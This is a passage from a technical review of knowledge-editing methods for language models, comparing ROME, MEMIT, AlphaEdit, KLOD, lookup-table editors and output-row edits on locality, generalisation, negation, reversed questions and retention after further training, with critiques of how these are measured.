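KLOD preserved far more unrelated answers than the other methods, though it still changed over half of them. It generalised less well than AlphaEdit and the two other fine-tuning methods. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, KLOD had the best generalisation (68.1 per cent) and the best locality (29.5 per cent). ROME's poor scores are unsurprising, because it was designed for one edit at a time.

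The term that preserves the other tokens' relative probabilities made the largest difference on CounterFact. Without it, locality on the Llama model fell from 44.8 to 9.2 per cent. When Jeong and colleagues kept that term and removed the one for other positions, locality was 41.3 per cent. With neither preservation term, stopping at 0.85 gave a locality of only 2.0 per cent. Raising the threshold $\alpha$ to almost 1 increased generalisation to 62.4 per cent but reduced locality to 19.5 per cent.

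KLOD also changed the relative probabilities much less than LocFT-BF did. On the edited prompts, the divergence between $q_0$ and $q$ was 0.147 for KLOD and 8.967 for LocFT-BF. On rewordings, which KLOD had not trained on, it was 0.579 and 8.124, respectively.

Editing a single output row makes this divergence exactly zero on every prompt, because it preserves the ratios between all other tokens. The edit can also satisfy the first term exactly, since it adds $D$ to the token's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. Raising the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.85 takes a $D$ of about 8.6. So for a one-token answer, a row edit satisfies the first two parts of KLOD's loss without training.

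The third part is harder because even a tenth of that rise on another prompt more than doubles the token's odds there. KLOD's loss also covers only the prompts being edited, so its good locality on other prompts is an experimental result, not a guarantee. A row edit may have a large effect on other prompts, but one can calculate that effect exactly.

With thousands of edits, the row method would lose some of its advantage. Editing a row leaves the probability ratios among the other tokens unchanged, but the ratios between edited tokens can change on any prompt. If each object had its own first token, storing all of CounterFact in the head would put about 29 facts in each edited row on average. That is below the earlier estimate of 40 facts per row for random keys, but real hidden states are more alike than random ones, and some objects appear much more often than others.

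### Editing facts in lookup tables

Some recent models store learned vectors in a table, which is much easier to address than an MLP. They look up each vector by the last few tokens of the text, known as an n-gram. In "The capital of Australia", for example, the model might retrieve one vector for "Australia" and another for "of Australia", and add both to its computation at that position. DeepSeek's Engram and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite use this design.

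*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) edits only these vectors. As in ROME, it first searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when added at the subject's last token. The search uses several wordings of the fact, which the model itself generates. The method then divides the required change among the table entries that those wordings use:

$$U = (A^{\top}A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^{\top}B$$

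Each row of $A$ stands for a wording and each column for an n-gram, with a 1 where the wording uses the n-gram. The rows of $B$ are the required changes, and the rows of $U$ are the changes to the table entries. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ penalises changes to entries that many texts use, so its purpose is similar to that of $C$ in the formula for output rows.

Suppose one wording uses the entries for "Australia" and "of Australia", with penalties of 1 and 0.1. The formula gives the first entry 8 per cent of the required change and the second 83 per cent. A prompt containing "of Australia" uses both entries and gets 92 per cent of the change, while one containing "in Australia" uses only the first and gets 8 per cent. This protects most texts about Australia, but it is also why the method needs several wordings.

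After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit scored 99.5 per cent for efficacy and 97.0 for generalisation. Locality was 85.2 per cent, compared with 86.8 before editing. MoEEdit, the best of the methods that changed other weights, scored 99.1 for efficacy, 67.1 for generalisation and 63.5 for locality. Direct fine-tuning of the table entries at the subject's last token matched EngramEdit's locality but generalised to only 59.1 per cent of rewordings.

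Selection by wording can miss a rewording of the edited question or wrongly include an unrelated question. About 2 per cent of new rewordings used none of the entries edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures to generalise. Over 92 per cent of new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the question used an edited entry.

A prompt that uses no edited entry gives exactly the same output as before. MLP and output-row edits don't guarantee this, because they respond to directions that every hidden state may contain to some degree. In practice, though, different n-grams share storage in these tables to save space, so an edit could still affect an unrelated phrase. The entries also correspond to phrases rather than facts. "The capital of Australia" and "the largest city of Australia" end in the same words, so later layers still have to distinguish the two questions,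 as they do with ROME.

*STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, January 2026) uses single tokens instead of n-grams. In many current models, an MLP multiplies two lists of numbers, both computed from the hidden state, before its last matrix. STEM replaces one of them with an entry from a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$y = W_d\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot U[t]\big)$$

The other list, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)$, still depends on the context and scales each number in the entry $U[t]$ for the current token $t$.

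In one demonstration, the prompt named Spain, but the researchers made the model look up Germany's entries instead, and the model then gave the capital as Berlin instead of Madrid. This intervention changed the factual answer, but it swaps everything the entries contain about the country, not just its capital. It is also a single example and doesn't measure efficacy or locality.

Like STEM's table, an output head has one row per token. The model uses STEM's entry for "Australia" only when that token appears in the text, so changing the entry could change the model's answers about other facts involving Australia. It uses Canberra's output row at every step to score Canberra as a possible next token, so changing that row could affect its answer to any prompt on which Canberra is plausible.

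## Whether edited models keep their other answers and use the new one

An edit can change some of a model's other answers even when the model gives the new answer on the edited prompt. The model may also fail to use the new answer on any other prompt. The studies that measured these failures edited weights inside the network, so applying their results to an edited output row is an inference.

### How researchers measure locality

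A locality score depends on the choice of prompts and on how the answers are compared. For an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, CounterFact's locality prompts are about other native French speakers, and the model passes a prompt if French stays more probable than English. ZsRE, another common data set, uses unrelated questions, and its score depends only on the top answer.

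The CounterFact comparison is lenient because it only checks that the original answer remains more probable than the new one. Suppose an edit lowers French from 0.80 to 0.30 on one of these prompts and raises English from 0.01 to 0.25. The prompt still passes, although sampling would now produce English a quarter of the time. A broken model that gives "the" a probability of 0.99 also passes if French has 0.002 and English 0.001. Comparing the top tokens before and after the edit would catch the second failure, but detecting the first requires comparing probabilities. The tiny divergence that Cho and colleagues reported compares average probabilities over a whole text, so it could also miss a large change on a few prompts.

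The number of test prompts also matters. If an edit changes a fraction $f$ of all unrelated answers, a test with $n$ random prompts has probability $(1-f)^n$ of missing the damage. When $f$ is 1 per cent, that probability is 90 per cent with ten prompts and 37 per cent with 100. A 95 per cent chance of detecting the damage requires 299 prompts. Even a large test can miss concentrated damage. For example, if an edit ruins every answer about Australia but no others, a thousand questions about other countries will not detect it.

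### A test that adds noise to prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tried to avoid depending on a fixed list of prompts. They take the input vectors of a CounterFact prompt and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. From 2,000 prompts they make 6,000 noisy inputs. These need no correct answers, because the test compares each model only with its own earlier version. If $h_{\text{pre}}$ and $h_{\text{post}}$ are the hidden states at the last token before and after editing, the score is

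$$\cos(h_{\text{pre}}, h_{\text{post}}) = \frac{h_{\text{pre}}\cdot h_{\text{post}}}{\lVert h_{\text{pre}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{post}}\rVert}$$

A second score measures the same thing on 5,000 ordinary text prompts. The table gives both scores, multiplied by 100, after 1,000 edits. Unedited models score 100 by definition. The locality columns use the CounterFact comparison.

| Model | Editor | Locality before | Locality after | Noisy inputs | Text prompts |
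|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78.7 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 78.7 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 83.9 | 70.8 | 83.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 83.9 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 90.0 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 90.0 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional tests may overestimate how robust editing methods are. The scores do show that the edits changed hidden states on many inputs, but a score of 67.7 doesn't mean that 67.7 per cent of answers survived. An answer changes only if its margin does, and the margin between tokens $a$ and $b$ moves by

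$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(h_{\text{post}} - h_{\text{pre}})$$

if the states are final hidden states. Two such states of length 64 with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 9 apart. If the two rows differ by a vector of length 1, the margin could move by anything up to 9 in either direction. A much larger movement at right angles to that vector would leave the margin unchanged.

The noise is also hard to interpret. It might turn "Australia" into something close to another country's name or into something unlike any word, depending on the size of a model's input vectors. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty to AlphaEdit to keep predictions stable on noisy inputs, the noisy-input score for Llama-3-8B rose only from 83.3 to 84.4. Locality rose from 77.2 to 80.0, while generalisation fell from 91.8 to 90.4.

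*Beyond Local Edits* defines locality on ZsRE as keeping the original prediction, so an unedited model should score 100 per cent. But GPT2-XL scores 24.7 unedited and 25.9 after editing with AlphaEdit. The scores therefore seem to measure the percentage of answers that are correct, and a model could lose some correct answers and gain as many others without changing its score.

This kind of test would not detect an edit to the output head. In a model with untied embeddings, changing Canberra's row does not change the final hidden state on any input, so both cosine scores would be exactly 100 even if the model answered every question with "Canberra". A test of head edits has to compare logits or probabilities.

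### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's usual locality prompts don't test whether editing one fact about a person changes the model's answers about other facts about that person. *Relation Also Knows*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, therefore adds questions about each edited subject's other relations. In one example, after an edit changes the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gives British answers to questions about other facts about him.

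The new questions use facts that the unedited model already gave as its top prediction, so that model scores 100 per cent by construction. An answer passes if it remains more probable than the object of the edit. On a question about Reus's club, for instance, the club's name must be more probable than "Britain". The table gives results for single edits, with 10,000 test cases for GPT2-XL, 2,000 for GPT-J and 1,000 for Llama-2. FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights can change.

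| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | FT-L | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT2-XL | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 | FT-L | 24.2 | 17.0 | 81.6 | 99.7 |
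| Llama-2 | ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 | RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

After a ROME edit to GPT2-XL, the new object was more probable than the right answer on 59 per cent of questions about the subject's other relations. This barely showed in the usual locality test, where the score for other subjects fell only from 78.6 to 76.0. The true error rate could be higher than 59 per cent, because the comparison doesn't count other wrong answers. If the new object were "Britain" and the model now said that Reus played for Manchester United, the answer would still pass as long as his real club remained more probable than "Britain".

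ROME's key depends little on the question, so *Relation Also Knows* proposes RETS, which edits a later MLP at the last token of the prompt, where the state also reflects the relation. RETS preserved answers about the subject's other relations much better than ROME did, but changed more answers about other subjects. Without an extra term to protect those answers, the score for other subjects fell to 35.1 for GPT2-XL and 23.7 for GPT-J.

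Like RETS, a row edit takes its input vector from the last position, so its spillover would probably be similar. Editing Canberra's row is more likely to change answers to questions about other capitals than the answer to a question about Australia's currency, where Canberra's logit should start far below that of "dollar".

### When the old answer returns

An edit can succeed on its own prompt and fail when other text comes first. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" precedes the edited prompt, the model answers Biden again. They also tried repeating the old answer several times, and adding up to three sentences from a Wikipedia summary about it.

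The table shows how often, in per cent, the old answer returned in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after CounterFact edits. All four methods had an efficacy of 100 per cent without the added text.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the added text had already restored the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or an older method called MEND, so these are not failure rates for all edits. This selection should have favoured AlphaEdit, which makes its high rates in the first two columns more striking. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's rates were 72.6, 68.0 and 55.4 per cent.

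To find out why the added text brought back the old answer, researchers copied hidden states from the run with that text into a run without it. Copying states from later layers at the last position made the old answer more probable than the new one. Copying states from earlier layers at the subject's position made the new answer less probable, but it still ranked above the old one.

According to the logit lens, a few attention heads in later layers wrote the old answer into the last position. Setting these heads' outputs to zero in the Llama model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The heads therefore contribute to the old answer's persistence, but even without them it remains more probable than the new one.

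Xie and colleagues interpret this as the return of original knowledge. The model could also be copying, because the added text names or describes the old answer. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B often repeated a false capital that it had just read in the prompt. Repeating an answer that was never correct, such as "Spanish" for Danielle Darrieux, could separate the two explanations. If Spanish then appeared as often as French did, copying alone could explain the result.

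Editing an output row raises the new answer's logit without lowering the old one's, so added text could still bring back the old answer. For example, if the edit puts Sydney's logit 1 above Canberra's, any added text that raises Canberra's logit by more than 1 relative to Sydney's will restore the old answer.

### Edited facts in the middle layers

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how edited and original facts develop from layer to layer. They sampled 1,000 CounterFact edits in which both the old and the new answer were single tokens. For an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to London, for example, they collected other facts with London as the answer, such as the city the Thames flows through, and kept those the model already knew. They applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt.

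The answer's probability rose gradually through the layers for the original facts, but for the edited facts it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model recalls edited facts through a shortcut that bypasses its usual reasoning.

A simpler explanation for the sharp rise could be that edited answers end up with higher probabilities. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that ROME gave new answers an average probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for facts from ordinary training. An answer with such a high final probability may well become visible earlier, even if the model produces it in the same way. A fairer comparison would match edited and ordinary facts by their final probability.

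Questions that require a further step give better evidence of a problem. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in London should also be able to say which country the tower is in. On a test of such reasoning, models edited with ROME scored 32.4 (GPT-J), 45.4 (Qwen2-7B) and 42.8 (Llama-3-8B), although efficacy was at least 99.8 per cent. The low scores could partly reflect the models' general difficulty with two-step questions. The STEAM method, which pulls an edited fact's hidden states in layers 13 to 17 towards the average state for original facts with the same answer, raised ROME's scores by only 2.0 to 4.6 points.

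An edit to London's output row doesn't change the logits for "France" and "England", so it can't correct a direct answer about the country. It could help only if the model first wrote "London" and then reasoned from its own text, as chatbots that work through a problem in steps might do.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that edits merely attach the new answer to the subject and make little use of the words in between. The researchers edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", then added "not" to the end of the prompt, which should stop the model from answering "English".

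The tests covered nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four data sets. The table shows how often the Llama model gave the new answer, as a percentage range across the nine methods.

| Data set | Edited prompt | With "not" added |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 |
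| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 |

Liu and colleagues claim that all nine methods collapse on all four data sets. That doesn't fit the last row, where adding "not" almost eliminated the new answer. When they made the edits with "not" in the prompt and tested without it, the Llama model gave the new answer 34 to 56 per cent of the time on Wiki-Counterfact, so the edits spread to the opposite question there.

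The main tables also leave out results for the unedited models, which makes the high figures harder to judge. "English" was already a true and natural way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", so some models may have given that answer before the edit.

In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a statement containing the new answer was true or false. The edited model's accuracy was 27.0 to 37.3 per cent on Multi-CounterFact and 45.6 to 55.4 per cent on ZsRE, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It therefore often rejected statements that it would itself have completed with the new answer. However, the correct response was always "true", so a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the score, and the test needs an equal number of false statements.

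A row edit would not affect the choice between "true" and "false", because changing the row for "English" changes neither of those logits. Its effect on negated prompts is less clear. The edit raises the logit for "English" by $u\cdot h$, and the final hidden state $h$ after "is not" differs from the one after "is". One could add negated prompts to the protected set, but this would work well only if the two states differ enough.

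### Questions that start from the new answer

Suppose ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but it doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, for example about the city's landmarks. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that each edit works in only one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits.

A prompt that never mentions the tower usually produces a key unlike the one for "Eiffel Tower", so under the ROME formula the edit adds very little to the MLP's output. Even a larger addition would promote "Rome" rather than "Eiffel".

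Editing the output row for "Rome" is certain to fail on the reversed question, because the answer needs a higher logit for the first token of "Eiffel Tower" and the edit leaves that logit unchanged. With tied embeddings, the edit also changes the input embedding of "Rome", but there is no reason to expect this to make the model answer "Eiffel Tower".

Good reversed questions are hard to write. A model asked for a landmark in Rome could reasonably name the Colosseum even if it had fully learned the edit that places the Eiffel Tower there. A question about an iron tower in Rome is more specific, but an unedited model might answer "Eiffel Tower" just because of the words "iron tower". The test therefore has to compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

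### Edits after further training

Developers often train an existing model for a particular purpose. Wen and Zhang tested whether edits survive further training in GPT-2 XL, using 50 edited facts and 100 original facts that the model had given with confidence. After editing, they trained the models on web text, other CounterFact facts, film-review classification or instruction following. They removed training texts that contained keywords from the tested facts.

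The models lost edited facts more often than original ones. The share of original facts they retained fell from 100 to about 80 per cent after editing, then stayed near that level through all four kinds of further training. The drop is surprising because Meng and colleagues found that a single ROME edit had little effect on other subjects, though the two studies scored answers differently.

How many edited facts a model retained depended on the editor and the training data. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest after training on web text, classification and instructions. But after training on other CounterFact facts, models edited with ROME retained the most. Wen and Zhang suggest this is because those facts have the same format as the edits. Models edited with MALMEN, which trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes, retained edited facts about as well as original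 ones, except after the CounterFact training.

In one example, ROME changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, with a probability of 0.992. During later training on web text, Apple's probability fell to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the data and 0.049 after 1.2 passes, when Intel led with 0.170. Microsoft, the original answer, did not return to the top three, but its probability before the edit was only 0.258. Usually, another answer of the same type replaced the edited one.

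The comparison is somewhat biased against editing, because the edited facts are false and conflict with other things the model has learned. A true fact that the model had not learned might last longer.

Freezing some layers helped an edited model keep its new facts during later training. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, the model retained the edited facts as well as the original ones. When they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, it retained the edited facts least well if those layers were centred on the edited layer.

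Freezing an edited output row would offer less protection. Every layer comes before the head, so training any of them can change the final hidden state from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$. If $u$ is the vector the edit added to the row, the rise in the edited logit then changes by $u\cdot\Delta h$, even though the row stays fixed. This change is likely to be larger when $u$ is long, as it can be when the edit avoids changing the logit on protected prompts.

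### When the training procedure or the test is at fault

Some editors do badly because researchers use them in unsuitable ways. In *Beyond Local Edits*, ROME, a single-edit method, had an efficacy of only 52.9 per cent on GPT2-XL after 1,000 edits in a row. That result doesn't show that ROME fails when it edits only one fact.

How well fine-tuning edits a model depends heavily on how it is done, despite its reputation as a weak method. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* reports results that match or beat specialised editors after two changes to the usual procedure. The first is to train the model to predict only the answer from the prompt, rather than the whole sentence. The second is to add unedited facts to the training data, along with the usual rewordings, to improve locality.

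The order of training also matters, because later facts can overwrite earlier ones if the model learns each fact completely before starting the next. Ordinary training reduces this by going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as LocFT-BF does. In the earlier comparison with KLOD, LocFT-BF made nearly every edit successfully but still changed nearly every unrelated answer.

In *Relation Also Knows*, fine-tuning GPT-J preserved answers about other subjects and other relations better than ROME did. It generalised to fewer than half of the rewordings, though training on more wordings might help. On Llama-2, its efficacy was only 24.2 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for the unedited model. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99 per cent of edits in the other two models, so unsuitable training settings are a more likely explanation for the Llama-2 result than a basic limit of the method.

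Fine-tuning still produced superficial edits, but in the Llama results on CounterFact the old answer returned less often than with the other methods in the table. Its locality was much worse, at 34 to 52 per cent compared with 88 to 92 per cent for AlphaEdit.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on negated, reversed and two-step questions, because fine-tuning can change the logits of all the tokens in their answers. They would then have to test the model on different questions, since it might learn each training question separately.
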